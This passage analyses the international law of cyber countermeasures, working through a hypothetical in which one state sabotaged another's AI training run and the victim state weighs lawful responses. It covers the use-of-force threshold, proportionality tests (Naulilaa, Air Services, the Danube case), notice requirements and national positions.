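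Corn and Jensen (2018), in *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, argue that the conditions on cyber countermeasures are so strict, compared with those on self-defence, that victims have an incentive to exaggerate. They single out the requirement of prior notice, the bans on anticipatory and collective countermeasures, and the rule that countermeasures can't be used against non-state groups. A government that can't respond effectively to a lesser wrong may call it an armed attack to gain more freedom. Their reasoning could also support allowing limited forcible countermeasures, since a victim allowed a small amount of force would have less reason to claim a right to a large amount. But it could equally support relaxing the other conditions so that states don't need to resort to force.

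### The majority's reply

Most lawyers answer that the Charter has no gap to fill. It bans force in general and makes two exceptions, self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the Security Council. A use of force that fits neither exception is unlawful, even if the other side used a little force first. The International Law Commission also left the question less open than Tsagourias suggests. It supported Article 50 with a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which says states must refrain from "acts of reprisals involving the use of force", and with several Security Council resolutions.

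The American strikes don't help the minority much either. The United States defended them as self-defence, even though its reasons sounded like those for a reprisal. If it believed forcible reprisals were lawful, it could have said so. A state that justifies its conduct under an accepted exception to a rule tends to confirm the rule.

Schmitt and Johnson found that no state had publicly endorsed Simma's suggestion. Australia, Britain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and the United States had rejected forcible countermeasures in cyberspace. Replying to Simma, Corten (2011) also argues that armed countermeasures remain illegal, though he accepts that a state may take some proportionate measures in self-defence or to police its own territory.

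The United States loses little by rejecting forcible countermeasures because it treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. On that view, State A could respond to the 200 burned-out chips with force in self-defence, if that force was necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier because no other government has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

A practical argument also supports the majority's rule. Each government decides for itself what the other has done, and cyber operations are easy to blame on the wrong state. If both sides could answer small uses of force with force, one mistake could start a series of reprisals in which each side believed the other had struck first. The rule disadvantages a state that suffers frequent minor attacks, but that state can still take countermeasures that don't involve force.

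The majority describes the present law more accurately. Even if the minority were right, State A would gain little. On most views, State B's operation wasn't force, because it broke no machines and disabled nothing the country depended on. And Simma would allow force only to fend off an attack, but State B's service has already left.

### State A's proposals

Interrupting Firm F's training for ten days is very unlikely to count as force. The effects are temporary, and one company's training run is not a power grid or a banking system. State A would still have to choose its method carefully, because disabling the cooling to stop the run could overheat the chips and cause physical damage.

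Corrupting the training data is probably not force either, as Corn and Jensen argued about data poisoning. But the damage may come later, and Australia considers the indirect consequences that a state should reasonably expect as well as the direct ones. If Firm F is training a model to manage an electricity network and corrupted data makes that model cause a fire, State A can't defend itself by saying that it only changed some files. And because the operation is secret, Firm F wouldn't know to keep the model out of use.

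Deleting the weights and backups is the hardest case to classify. Under a test that requires physical damage it isn't force, because the computers still work and Firm F can train new models on them. It might be force under a test that counts loss of function, since the weights make the system useful, but governments that accept such a test mostly have critical infrastructure in mind. The financial loss might run to billions of dollars, but it would fall mainly on one company, whereas Norway's example involves damage to a whole economy.

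Deleting Firm F's models is probably not force if they are just commercial products. If ministries, hospitals and banks all depended on them, deleting them could stop essential services across the country, and several governments might well call that force. The permanence of the loss would make this more likely. NATO's cyber doctrine, for example, lists the reversibility of the effects as a factor to consider.

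Causing more than trivial physical damage to the data centre is force, whether State A uses a bomb, an agent with a hammer or a computer program. State A therefore can't carry out this proposal as a countermeasure, even if it plans to destroy only $10 million of equipment in response to its own $120 million loss, because the ban has no exception for force that does less harm than the original wrong.

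If State A calls the corrupted training run a use of force to make State B's wrong sound graver, consistency would probably require it to classify corrupting Firm F's data as force too, which would rule out its own second proposal. Schmitt and Johnson identify a similar danger in responding in kind. A state may think that neither the original operation nor its matching response is force, and then find that other governments or a court classify both as force. Its response would then be an unlawful forcible countermeasure.

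### When self-defence would be available

State A could use force if State B's operation had been an armed attack. Most governments that have addressed what counts as an armed attack again look at scale and effects, but require more of both than they do for a use of force. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life.

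The corrupted training run falls well short of this. Nobody was hurt, the machines still work, and the project could start again. The American position lowers the threshold for an armed attack to the level of force, but State B's operation probably didn't reach even that.

France has gone furthest on economic harm. Its armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that a cyber operation causing considerable economic damage could be an armed attack, and gave the example of one that paralyses "whole swathes of the country's activity". A month's delay and a $120 million loss at one project fall far short of that example. The test is the harm the operation caused or was about to cause. State A may believe that falling behind in AI threatens its future security, but a strategic disadvantage isn't comparable to a bombing.

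The analysis could change if State B had corrupted a model that already helped to direct air traffic and planes had collided, because the deaths would matter far more than the altered data. It could also change if the training run were one target in a larger campaign. The Tallinn experts, France, Singapore and NATO all accept that related operations can together amount to an armed attack even if none does alone. The experts require that the same attacker, or attackers acting together, be responsible for all of them. Ten corrupted training runs would still be a doubtful case, because even together they would cause no physical damage.

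If there had been an armed attack, State A's response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Force would be necessary only if State A couldn't stop the attack without it. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as an objective question that leaves no room for a government's discretion. It doubted that the American strikes on Iran's oil platforms were necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity there.

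In self-defence, proportionality limits force to what is needed to end the attack. State A may need to do more damage than it has suffered, or much less. It doesn't have to respond in kind, so it could answer a cyber operation with a missile. Article 51 would also require State A to report its action to the Security Council immediately, which makes self-defence a poor legal basis for an operation it wants to keep secret.

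Suppose State B were using computers in Firm F's data centre to shut down the cooling at a nuclear plant in State A. If State A could block the commands or disable those computers remotely, it could not lawfully bomb the building. If neither worked and a meltdown was close, it could lawfully destroy the equipment, even though a private company owned it. But if State B had called off the operation a month earlier and no further attack was coming, bombing the data centre would be an armed reprisal.

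## Proportionality

A countermeasure that involves no force can still be unlawful if it does too much harm. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and "the rights in question". Rule 23 of the Tallinn Manual applies the same limit to countermeasures against cyber operations.

State A therefore has to compare the harm it would do with the harm it suffered. The gravity of the breach can change the result even when the damage is the same. If State B had only failed to stop private hackers, State A might still have lost $120 million, but the breach would be less grave than a deliberate attack by an intelligence service and would justify a weaker response.

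According to the International Law Commission, the rights in question include those of the responsible state, so State A must consider how its response would affect State B's rights. The Commission added that the position of other affected states may count. It also warned that breaking the law doesn't expose a state to every "form or combination" of countermeasures. State A can't avoid the limit by splitting one large response into five small ones.

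Acts of retorsion, such as a lawful ban on Firm F's products, don't count towards the total, even if they cost the firm more than State A lost.

### How the test differs from those for war and self-defence

In self-defence, a state may use the force it needs to end the attack. But a countermeasure can be disproportionate even if nothing less would secure compliance. Suppose State B is so rich that its ministers would ignore a $40 million loss at Firm F, and only the firm's ruin would make them pay. State A still couldn't lawfully ruin the firm. The Commission wrote that proportionality has a function "partly independent" of whether the measure was needed to secure compliance. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, likewise treats a measure's ability to induce compliance and its fit with the original wrong as separate criteria.

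If the limit depended on what was needed to make a state comply, the most stubborn governments would expose their companies and citizens to the most harm, and a trivial debt could justify an enormous response. The limit also helps tribunals judge a state's purpose, since the Commission thought that a clearly disproportionate measure might well be a punishment. One can still object that the limit defeats the purpose of countermeasures, because the strongest response the law permits may be too weak to work.

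In the law of armed conflict, commanders compare the harm they expect to cause civilians with the military advantage they expect to gain. An important enough target can therefore justify some civilian deaths. State A can't use that comparison to justify harming Firm F's customers, because strategic gain is not a permitted purpose of countermeasures.

### Naulilaa

In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, a German party from South West Africa crossed into Angola, a Portuguese colony, and went to the fort at Naulilaa. After a misunderstanding made worse by a poor interpreter, Portuguese soldiers killed three of the Germans. German troops then attacked several Portuguese posts as a reprisal, and in December they attacked Naulilaa itself.

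The arbitrators who decided the Naulilaa case in 1928 found that Portugal had committed no wrongful act and that Germany had not demanded redress before attacking. Either finding alone would have defeated Germany's defence. They added that even if the law did not require a reprisal to be roughly proportionate to the offence, one out of all proportion to it would be excessive and unlawful.

The *Naulilaa* tribunal ruled out grossly excessive reprisals but did not decide how closely a response must match the wrong. Few governments would have trouble staying within that limit. Today the ban on force would make the German attacks unlawful whatever their scale, so the case matters mainly for the principle of proportionality, which later tribunals applied to peaceful measures.

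### Air Services

In the air services dispute, a tribunal had to make a closer comparison. IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a summary from a law institute at New York University, gives the background. France and the United States had agreed on air routes in 1946, and notes exchanged in 1960 allowed American airlines to fly from the west coast to Paris through London. In 1978, Pan American announced that it would resume the service with a change to a smaller plane in London, and France objected that the agreement didn't allow the change.

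The Commission describes Air France's flights to Los Angeles as suspended, but Margulies notes that the United States only threatened to suspend them. The governments agreed to arbitrate before the American order took effect.

France had objected to the way Pan American ran one service, and in principle the airline could have kept flying by using the same large plane all the way. The American measure would have ended Air France's Los Angeles service altogether. The Commission thought it was rather more severe in its economic effect than the French measure.

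The tribunal nevertheless upheld the American countermeasure. The majority wrote that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the breach, but that a tribunal can judge this only approximately. It looked beyond the airlines' losses because France's refusal also raised a question of principle about changing planes in third countries. The United States had made similar agreements with many other governments, so accepting France's interpretation could have damaged its aviation policy elsewhere. Taking this into account, the tribunal found that the American measure did not appear "clearly disproportionate".

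The majority admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence for a firm conclusion. Paul Reuter, the third arbitrator, accepted the majority's legal test but had "serious doubts" that the American measure met it.

Margulies infers from the award that an injured state enjoys a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference in choosing its response. He argues that the word "approximation" makes sense only if the response may somewhat exceed the wrong, since a clearly smaller one would be lawful anyway. He adds that if any excess were unlawful, a careful government would aim well below the harm it had suffered, and its response might achieve nothing.

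The practical argument is better than the argument about the word. The majority may have meant only that nobody could measure the two sides' losses precisely, not that a state may inflict a greater loss than it suffered. The Commission also chose the positive word "commensurate" for Article 51 because it feared that a negative test, such as a ban on clear disproportion, might allow too much latitude. A small excess is probably lawful, especially when the harms are hard to measure, but the award is weak support for a large one.

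### The diversion of the Danube

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, citing mainly environmental dangers, and later abandoned the project. Czechoslovakia had already built much of its part. In October 1992 it dammed the river on its own territory and diverted most of the water through a canal that fed its power station at Gabčíkovo and rejoined the river downstream.

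The International Court of Justice held that Hungary's refusal to finish the project was an unjustified breach, but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the shared river was too severe a response. The diversion gave Czechoslovakia control of the river and deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the river's resources, and it continued to affect the ecology of the Hungarian bank.

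Czechoslovakia had a serious financial grievance, since Hungary had left it with an expensive, unfinished project. But the Court assessed proportionality by the nature of Hungary's right to the river, without adding up what each country had lost. Margulies explains the result similarly, contrasting Czechoslovakia's fiscal interests with Hungary's more important rights in the Danube.

The subject of the response was also close to that of the breach. Hungary had broken a treaty that provided for diverting the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting it unilaterally. But Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project in which it would share the control and the benefits. A response can therefore be disproportionate even if it concerns the same river as the breach and resembles something the other state once accepted.

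### Answering in kind

State A needn't respond in kind, but the Commission thought a countermeasure was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one, as in the air services dispute.

Schmitt and Johnson explain why proportionality can be hard to judge. Suppose a hostile operation disables a government agency's computers, and the victim disables a private company's computers in return. People would probably describe the first harm as a loss of public services and the second as a loss of money, and there is no common measure for comparing them. International law also doesn't rank the rights involved, so lawyers can't easily say whether a violation of sovereignty is worse than a prohibited intervention. Most of these difficulties disappear if the two operations have similar effects and breach the same rule.

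Schmitt and Johnson use "response in kind" to mean a response whose effects are similar in nature and scale to those of the first attack, though its target may differ. In their example, one state floods another's financial network with traffic, and the victim does the same to the first state's manufacturers. The response would be acceptable as long as its economic and other consequences weren't excessive compared with those of the attack.

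Corrupting Firm F's training data is the proposal closest to what State B did. However, until State A knows how much harm would follow, it can say only that the methods are similar. State B corrupted one run, which State A discovered and abandoned. If Firm F trained five models on bad data and sold them to hospitals, the harm would be far greater.

A response that differs in kind from the original attack can sometimes be easier to compare with the injury. If State A freezes $120 million of State B's bank deposits until State B pays for the lost computing, State A can state both the amount frozen and the value of the computing to the dollar. State B would get the deposits back once it complied, so it would lose only the use of the money in the meantime. The harm from sabotaging a company has no such obvious measure, even when the sabotage resembles the original attack.

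### A duty to take precautions

The law of armed conflict expressly requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, meaning those that are practicable given a state's resources, technology and tactical needs. Margulies argues that proportionality in countermeasures includes a similar duty. He is mainly concerned with autonomous cyber agents, programs that choose and carry out actions without a person's prior approval. These agents react faster than people, but small changes in their inputs can produce arbitrary errors, and nobody may be able to explain the agents' decisions.

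An available technical safeguard might halve the inconvenience that a countermeasure causes civilians without making the measure less effective. Margulies thinks that the avoidable half is then excessive, so a state that omits the safeguard acts disproportionately.

He groups the precautions under four headings:

- **Reconnaissance:** mapping the target's network in advance, by espionage if necessary.
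- **Coordination:** using several systems or methods that can catch one another's errors.
- **Repairs:** helping to restore damaged systems afterwards, for instance by supplying a software patch.
- **Review:** regularly checking how autonomous agents perform in use.

Margulies separates two versions of the duty to take precautions. In the stronger version, a state breaks the law by omitting a feasible precaution, even if its countermeasure is otherwise proportionate. He accepts that this is not yet law but expects it to become so. In the weaker version, which he regards as existing law, precautions are evidence that the response was proportionate. A state that took them also deserves some leeway if the effects turn out slightly worse than planned.

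Margulies's best authority is the Tallinn Manual, which calls for "considerable care" and a full assessment before a countermeasure, including mapping the target system and reviewing the relevant intelligence. He also relies on the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, which says that cyber operations shouldn't inconvenience civilians unnecessarily. But, as he acknowledges, the military lawyer Gary Brown has objected that this is American policy and not a legal rule.

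Another problem with the stronger version is that Article 51 compares a countermeasure with the injury, not with the mildest alternative. If State B caused $120 million of damage, a response that costs $40 million isn't incommensurate just because another would have cost $20 million. A duty to choose the milder measure would have to come from outside Article 51. The United States and Denmark say that countermeasures must be necessary as well as proportionate, which might create such a duty, but Dias finds it unclear what they mean by "necessary".

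The weaker version is convincing and would make a practical difference here. Before interrupting Firm F's training, State A could confirm that the firm had recently saved its work, test its own program on a copy of the firm's software, make sure that the program couldn't reach the cooling system, and prepare instructions for restoring access. If a tribunal later examined the operation, records of these steps would help State A much more than a general assurance that it had tried to limit the damage.

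Margulies would sometimes require a state to spy on foreign networks so that it could respond precisely later. But on the African Union's view of sovereignty, breaking into Firm F's network to map it would itself be a breach, and State A would have to excuse that too.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose that State A's officials estimate what their proposals would cost Firm F. Interrupting its training for ten days would cost $40 million. Deleting its weights and backups would cost $900 million and set the firm back by a year. (Damaging the data centre would be a use of force, so no estimate could make it a lawful countermeasure.)

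State A lost $120 million over 30 days, or $4 million a day. Firm F would lose money at the same rate during an interruption, so the loss from a longer one is easy to calculate. To estimate the effect of corrupted data, we can assume that each day of training on it also wastes $4 million, and that State A reveals the corruption after 60 days.

| Measure | Cost to Firm F | Compared with State A's loss | Time Firm F loses |
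|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt training for 10 days | $40 million | One third | 10 days |
| Interrupt training for 30 days | $120 million | Equal | 30 days |
| Corrupt the data for 60 days | $240 million | Twice | 60 days |
| Delete the weights and backups | $900 million | 7.5 times | One year |

On these figures, the ten-day interruption is well within the limit. State A could extend it if State B still refused to pay, although after 30 days the cost to Firm F would exceed State A's own loss. The limit need not be exactly $120 million, because the air services tribunal allowed a response somewhat harsher than the breach. But four ten-day interruptions would cost Firm F $160 million, and State A would have to justify them together.

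It is doubtful that corrupting the data for 60 days would be proportionate. A response that causes twice the loss of the original wrong isn't automatically unlawful, but State A would need a good reason for the difference, and it could have stopped the loss at $120 million by revealing the operation after 30 days.

Deletion looks disproportionate by either measure. Firm F would lose 7.5 times as much money as State A did, and about 12 times as much time. Uncertainty about the estimates is unlikely to change this conclusion. Even if State A's financial loss were twice the estimate and Firm F's were half, Firm F would still lose nearly twice as much money as State A.

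On most views of sovereignty, State A could not count the copied weights as part of its loss, because copying them was not a breach. If it could, and the weights were worth $1 billion, the $900 million loss would look moderate by comparison. But the two losses would still differ in kind, because State A can still use its model, whereas Firm F would have nothing left to use. Comparing only the prices would hide why deletion is so severe, much as comparing building costs would have missed what Hungary lost on the Danube.

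### What the money leaves out

State A's officials may say that $120 million understates their loss because the month's delay also lost them their lead over State B. That loss may be real, but they would have to count Firm F's lost position too. If they valued State A's month at $1 billion, Firm F's ten days would be worth about $333 million at the same rate, and its year about $12 billion. The interruption would still cost Firm F about a third of what State A lost, and deletion about 12 times that loss.

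A day of delay might not matter equally to both sides, however. Losing ten days just before a product launch could matter more to Firm F than losing a month in the middle of a five-year research programme matters to State A. The officials would have to look at what each side was doing at the time, and they would be guessing, because nobody knows how the competition will turn out.

State A might also appeal to the principle that governments shouldn't sabotage one another's AI research. The Air Services award allows principles to carry some weight, but in that case the United States could point to a network of agreements that France's interpretation might have affected. State A would need something as concrete, such as joint research projects that other governments would leave if nobody responded to the attack. Otherwise any injured state could justify a larger response by describing its grievance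 as a great principle. It would also be odd for State A to defend this principle by sabotaging Firm F.

Possible losses to Firm F's customers make the calculation harder still. An interruption might cost them very little, but if deletion shut down a service that 20,000 businesses used and each lost $10,000, the total would rise by $200 million to $1.1 billion. Margulies makes a similar point about an attack that blocks access to a financial network. The network recovers when the attack ends, but investors may have missed trades they can't make later, and their combined losses may be disproportionate.

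Corrupted data could also spread beyond Firm F. The firm might sell the dataset to other developers, or other developers might train their own models on the answers of Firm F's model. State A could give Firm F a list of the altered files after 60 days, but State A and Firm F might not know who else had used the data. The $240 million estimate covers only Firm F's computing, so the total cost could be much higher, including losses in State C and other countries.

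### Estimates made in advance

State A has to choose its response before it knows the effects. Suppose its engineers expect a ten-day interruption to cost $40 million, a third of State A's own loss, but see a one-in-ten chance that it will destroy the saved work and raise the cost to $900 million. The expected cost is 0.9 × $40 million plus 0.1 × $900 million, or $126 million, which is slightly more than State A's entire loss. If the engineers could reduce the risk to one in a hundred by checking the backups first, the expected cost would fall to $48.6 million.

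Article 51 doesn't specify whether a tribunal should use this kind of estimate or the damage that actually occurs. In the law of armed conflict, the test is the harm the attacker expected. But in the Danube case the Court said that the "effects" of a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, which suggests that the actual damage matters. If the unlikely accident happened and Firm F lost $900 million, State A's careful estimate might not be a complete defence.

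Margulies would give State A some leeway if it had taken precautions, but he has modest excesses in mind, and this one would be $780 million. A tribunal might excuse an effect that was too remote for anyone to foresee, but it would have less reason to excuse one that State A's own engineers had predicted and State A had decided to risk.

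## The demand, the notice and the problem of secrecy

Even a proportionate countermeasure can be unlawful if State A skips the steps that Article 52 requires beforehand. State A has to call on State B to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. State A's intelligence officers will dislike all three steps, because each gives State B advance warning.

### The demand

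In the demand (sometimes called by its French name, *sommation*), the injured state says what the other state did wrong and calls on it to stop or make reparation. The demand is the best established of the steps. The *Naulilaa* arbitrators held that a reprisal was unlawful without an earlier, unsuccessful demand. The International Court of Justice also required a demand in the Danube case, and Czechoslovakia met that condition because it had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work.

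Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, then the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on state responsibility, reviewed past incidents in 1992. As Dias reports, he found that states had made a demand first in the overwhelming majority of them, even when the matter was urgent. The exceptions included some asset freezes, but he thought the governments in those cases were already arguing openly, so a formal demand would have added nothing.

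The requirement also fits the purpose of countermeasures, because State B can't meet a demand it has never received, and its foreign minister may not know what the intelligence service did.

A demand needs no special form, and there is no fixed waiting period. Dias thinks a very general condemnation or an earlier UN resolution might be enough, if it covers the wrongful act in question. That may be right for an invasion, where everyone knows what the complaint is. But if State A's spokesman merely condemned "malicious cyber activity" by foreign governments, State B could fairly say that nobody had asked it for anything.

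### Notice and the offer to negotiate

The International Law Commission required notice because countermeasures can have serious consequences, and the other state should have a chance to reconsider before they begin. The injured state may send the demand and the notice close together, or even at the same time. Most lawyers accept that it may also take countermeasures while negotiations continue.

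It is less clear that customary law requires this second step. While the Commission was drafting the Articles, governments including Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States denied that states had a strict duty to give notice and offer talks first. States sometimes need to act quickly or covertly, and some governments also objected that a duty to offer negotiations would limit their choice of how to settle a dispute.

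The air services tribunal said that countermeasures should be "accompanied by a genuine effort at resolving the dispute", which doesn't necessarily require the effort to come first. Dias concludes that an injured state should normally give notice and offer to negotiate beforehand. She thinks it may act first, even if nothing is urgent, when notice would defeat the purpose of the measure and a peaceful settlement would still be possible afterwards.

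State A could take all three steps in one diplomatic note:

"In March your intelligence service entered the computers of our national AI project and corrupted a training run, in breach of our sovereignty. We call on you to pay $120 million for the lost computing by 30 June. We have decided to take countermeasures if you do not pay, and we offer to begin negotiations at once."

The note doesn't mention Firm F. Article 52 requires notice of a decision to take countermeasures, but its wording doesn't oblige State A to reveal the target or the method. If State A believes that State B also owes reparation for the copied weights, it should also demand that State B delete them, because a later countermeasure can't enforce a claim that State A never made.

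### Urgent measures

Article 52(2) lets an injured state take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice or offering to negotiate. Those rights include the right to take countermeasures. The Commission was thinking of a state that refuses any redress and, once warned, could empty its bank accounts in the injured state within hours. The injured state may freeze the accounts first and negotiate afterwards.

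The exception doesn't cover the demand, but in an urgent case the injured state could probably make its demand and then act immediately. An earlier draft of the article would have allowed this.

The case can still be urgent even though State B's attack is over. In the bank example too, the wrongful act may have ended, and the case is urgent because the money is about to disappear. State A's lawyers could argue that State A could lose its access to Firm F's network just as easily. Once State B receives the note, it will warn its AI companies, and Firm F's engineers may find and close the hole that State A planned to use.

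This argument has some force, but most cyber operations depend on a weakness that the target hasn't noticed, so the exception would cover nearly all of them and leave little of the rule. The right to take countermeasures is also distinct from the ability to take a particular one. If State A can freeze State B's deposits instead, it still has a remedy after losing its way into Firm F's network, and State B will still owe the $120 million next month.

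The wording of Article 52 gives State A no good case for interrupting Firm F's training without notice. State A might have a case if State B were moving its assets out of reach and the interruption were the only effective pressure left. Secretly corrupting the firm's data for 60 days would be hard to describe as urgent in any circumstances.

### Where governments stand

Several governments would give State A more freedom than the Articles do. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, a page from its online guide to cyber law, collects national positions on the question. The main differences are these:

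| Government | Must the victim demand compliance first? | Must it give notice of the countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2024), Austria (2024) | Yes | Yes, except in urgent cases |
| France (2019) | Unclear | Yes, unless it needs to protect its rights |
| Italy (2021), Switzerland (2021) | Yes, unless it must act immediately | Yes, unless it must act immediately |
| United States (2020 and 2021) | Generally, except in urgent cases | Traditionally yes, but states differ |
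| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose | Yes, unless this would defeat the purpose |
| Norway (2021) | It should report the breach and the grounds for attribution | Yes, unless notice would expose methods or spoil the effect |
| Israel (2020) | Not stated | No absolute duty |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not always | Not always |

None of these governments insists on notice in every case. France thinks urgent countermeasures are particularly relevant in cyberspace because attackers hide and are hard to trace. The Netherlands and Sweden also accept an exception for urgency.

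Governments also disagree about whether an injured state may ever skip the demand as well as the notice. Dias counts five states that think it may in exceptional cases: Britain, Costa Rica, Italy, Switzerland and the United States. She thinks this is not yet the law and that changing the rule would take more state practice.

The other question is whether a state may skip notice merely to protect its methods, when it has plenty of time. Norway and Britain say it may. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said it "could not be right" for international law to make a state expose highly sensitive capabilities. But Britain adds that the decision to act without notice must itself be necessary and proportionate to the aim of making the other state comply.

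Other governments are less definite. Canada says that state practice still has to settle the scope of the notice requirement in cyberspace. Denmark accepts a duty to notify but doubts that notice is feasible in every case. Brazil questions whether there is enough state practice to show that customary law permits countermeasures at all.

The newer statements have not settled the matter. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) lists the requirements for any countermeasure, which cover its purpose, its target, the ban on force and other peremptory rules, necessity, and proportionality. The list includes neither a demand nor notice. New Zealand may think the law doesn't require them, or it may have listed only the limits on the measure itself, so a state that relied on the omission would be taking a risk.

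South Korea also published a position in 2025. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, it accepts countermeasures in cyberspace and argues that they may be needed because anonymous attacks put the victim at a structural disadvantage. That is a reason to give victims more freedom to respond, but it doesn't show that they may act without warning. A victim can't take countermeasures until it knows who attacked it, and by then it can usually send the attacker a note first.

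### The arguments about warning

Israel has made the practical case against requiring notice most clearly. A government can announce a tariff in advance and the other side can do little to avoid it. But a state that expects a cyber operation can block it, and the injured state would then lose both its access to the other side's systems and its leverage.

Britain's concern is instead that even a successful operation might reveal how State A gets into foreign networks, and State B could use that knowledge to protect its military systems as well as Firm F. If State A spent years developing the technique, it might lose more from the disclosure than the $120 million it is trying to recover.

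State A can give notice without describing the technique. The operation itself is more likely than the notice to expose the technique, because Firm F's engineers will investigate why their training stopped. The risk of losing access is a stronger objection to giving notice, since even a vague warning might lead State B to tighten security everywhere. But State B would have to protect every company and ministry without knowing which one State A had chosen, and it might pay in response to the warning alone.

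One argument for notice is that it gives the target state a chance to avoid the countermeasure altogether. If State A takes countermeasures against State B without notice, State B learns how it could have prevented the harm only after suffering it. The International Law Commission expected that states would usually negotiate in detail before even considering countermeasures.

Silence also makes escalation more likely. Suppose Firm F's training stops without explanation and investigators trace the operation to State A. If State B's leaders have never heard of the earlier attack, they would think this one was unprovoked and might take countermeasures of their own. Or State A may have blamed the wrong country, and a note would have given State B the chance to say so. Brazil warns that attackers can disguise their origin and that cyber disputes can move very quickly, which makes a hasty response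 against an innocent state more dangerous.

Germany says that a state may carry out cyber reconnaissance to explore its options for countermeasures, provided that the reconnaissance itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. On the African Union's view of sovereignty, State A should therefore make its demand before it breaks into Firm F's network to look around, not just before it stops the training.

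### Can a countermeasure stay secret?

Article 52 requires State A to notify State B but not the public, so State A can send its demand through a confidential channel. The Articles wouldn't prevent the two governments from settling the whole dispute in secret.

Keeping the countermeasure secret from State B itself is harder to justify. Even the British position is only about *prior* notice, not about whether the responsible state must ever be told. If State A told State B about the interruption an hour after it began, State B would still know whom to pay and how to get the firm's training restarted. If State A never did, State B wouldn't know it was under pressure.

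There may be an exception where the injured state stops the breach directly, as Dias argues. In Norway's example, the victim of election interference carries out a cyber operation that disrupts the other state's ability to interfere. But State A is seeking reparation, which State B has to decide to provide, so State A can't keep an operation against Firm F secret from State B throughout.

Secrecy would also make the excuse harder to prove. If State B discovered the operation two years later and brought a claim, State A would have to admit what it had done and show that the operation was a countermeasure at the time. A dated demand would be good evidence. Without one, State A would rely on its internal memoranda, and a tribunal might suspect that its lawyers devised the justification afterwards.

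### If the dispute goes to court

Under Article 52(3), State A may not take countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. It must suspend existing countermeasures "without undue delay", which allows a little time for practical arrangements. Most states and scholars accept this rule.

The reason is that State A can ask the court for provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect its rights until judgment. The International Court of Justice held in *LaGrand* in June 2001 that its provisional measures are binding. The Court might order State B not to use the copied weights, but it would be unlikely to make State B pay the $120 million before deciding who was right. State A would therefore lose some leverage by suspending its countermeasures.

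State B's operation has already ended, so the first half of the test is met. If State B filed a case at the International Court the day after Firm F's training stopped, State A would have to let the training resume. The Commission considered a case pending there from the moment of filing, even if the states dispute jurisdiction. But it assumed that the court has jurisdiction, so a hopeless application shouldn't protect State B for long. An arbitration is pending only once the tribunal exists, which may take months.

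State B can't stop countermeasures by raising the matter at the UN Security Council, because the Council is a political body. An arbitration between State B and a private company doesn't stop them either, although the Commission thought that countermeasures would then be justified only in exceptional cases.

Article 52(4) removes the protection if State B doesn't take part in good faith, for instance if it refuses to help set up the tribunal, ignores a provisional order or rejects the final judgment. State A could then resume the interruption it had suspended, but it could not have suspended the deletion of Firm F's weights.

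Some national positions could bar State A from taking countermeasures even without a court case. The United States said in 2021 that countermeasures must be suspended once the wrongful act has ceased, and did not mention a court. This may be a shortened version of Article 52(3). Denmark wrote in 2023 that countermeasures may last only while the other state "continues its illegal acts", though it also named reparation as one of their aims. These two statements are consistent if refusing to pay reparation is itself a continuing illegal act. Otherwise, State A could not take countermeasures over an attack that ended before anyone noticed it.

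### The missing state practice

No government appears to have publicly justified a particular cyber operation as a countermeasure. Dias notes that states rarely use the label even outside cyberspace. One of the few explicit uses she cites is the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows countermeasures against economic pressure from other countries.

The United States has come close to providing a cyber example. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* notes that the United States has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine. Countermeasures have come up in the debate as one possible justification, but the fact that lawyers could make that argument does not show that the US government relied on it.

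Governments have good reasons to keep quiet. A state that invokes countermeasures has to admit the operation, accuse another state of a specific breach and commit itself to a view of the law that others may later use against it. It may also think it needs no excuse because its operation broke no rule. In his 2020 speech, Ney said that countermeasures are often unavailable because the Defense Department can't tell in time whether an attack was wrongful and which state was responsible.

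Claims about custom therefore have little support. The Asan Institute (2025), a South Korean think tank, points out that a national position declares how a government intends to apply the law but doesn't guarantee that it will do so. Most positions also leave open how the rules would apply to specific incidents. If Britain or Israel has carried out countermeasures in secret, other governments have had no chance to accept or reject them, so those operations can hardly have changed the law.

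The lack of practice is a problem for both sides, because nobody can point to a series of cyber countermeasures that states announced in advance either. But those who would keep the demand requirement can rely on the older cases and on Arangio-Ruiz's survey, which weren't limited to any one technology, while those who want an exception for cyberspace have mainly their own statements. If State A struck Firm F without telling State B, it could quote several governments in its defence, but it couldn't cite a known case in which other states had accepted such an operation as a lawful countermeasure.

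## Third states that are harmed and allies that want to help

State A may meet every condition for countermeasures against State B and still wrong State C, where Firm F keeps some of its computers. State C hasn't broken any duty to State A, so State A can't take countermeasures against it.

Article 49 allows countermeasures only against the responsible state. The International Law Commission called their effect "relative", meaning that the same operation can be lawful towards the responsible state and unlawful towards a third state. Rule 25 of the Tallinn Manual likewise prohibits a countermeasure that breaches a duty to a third state.

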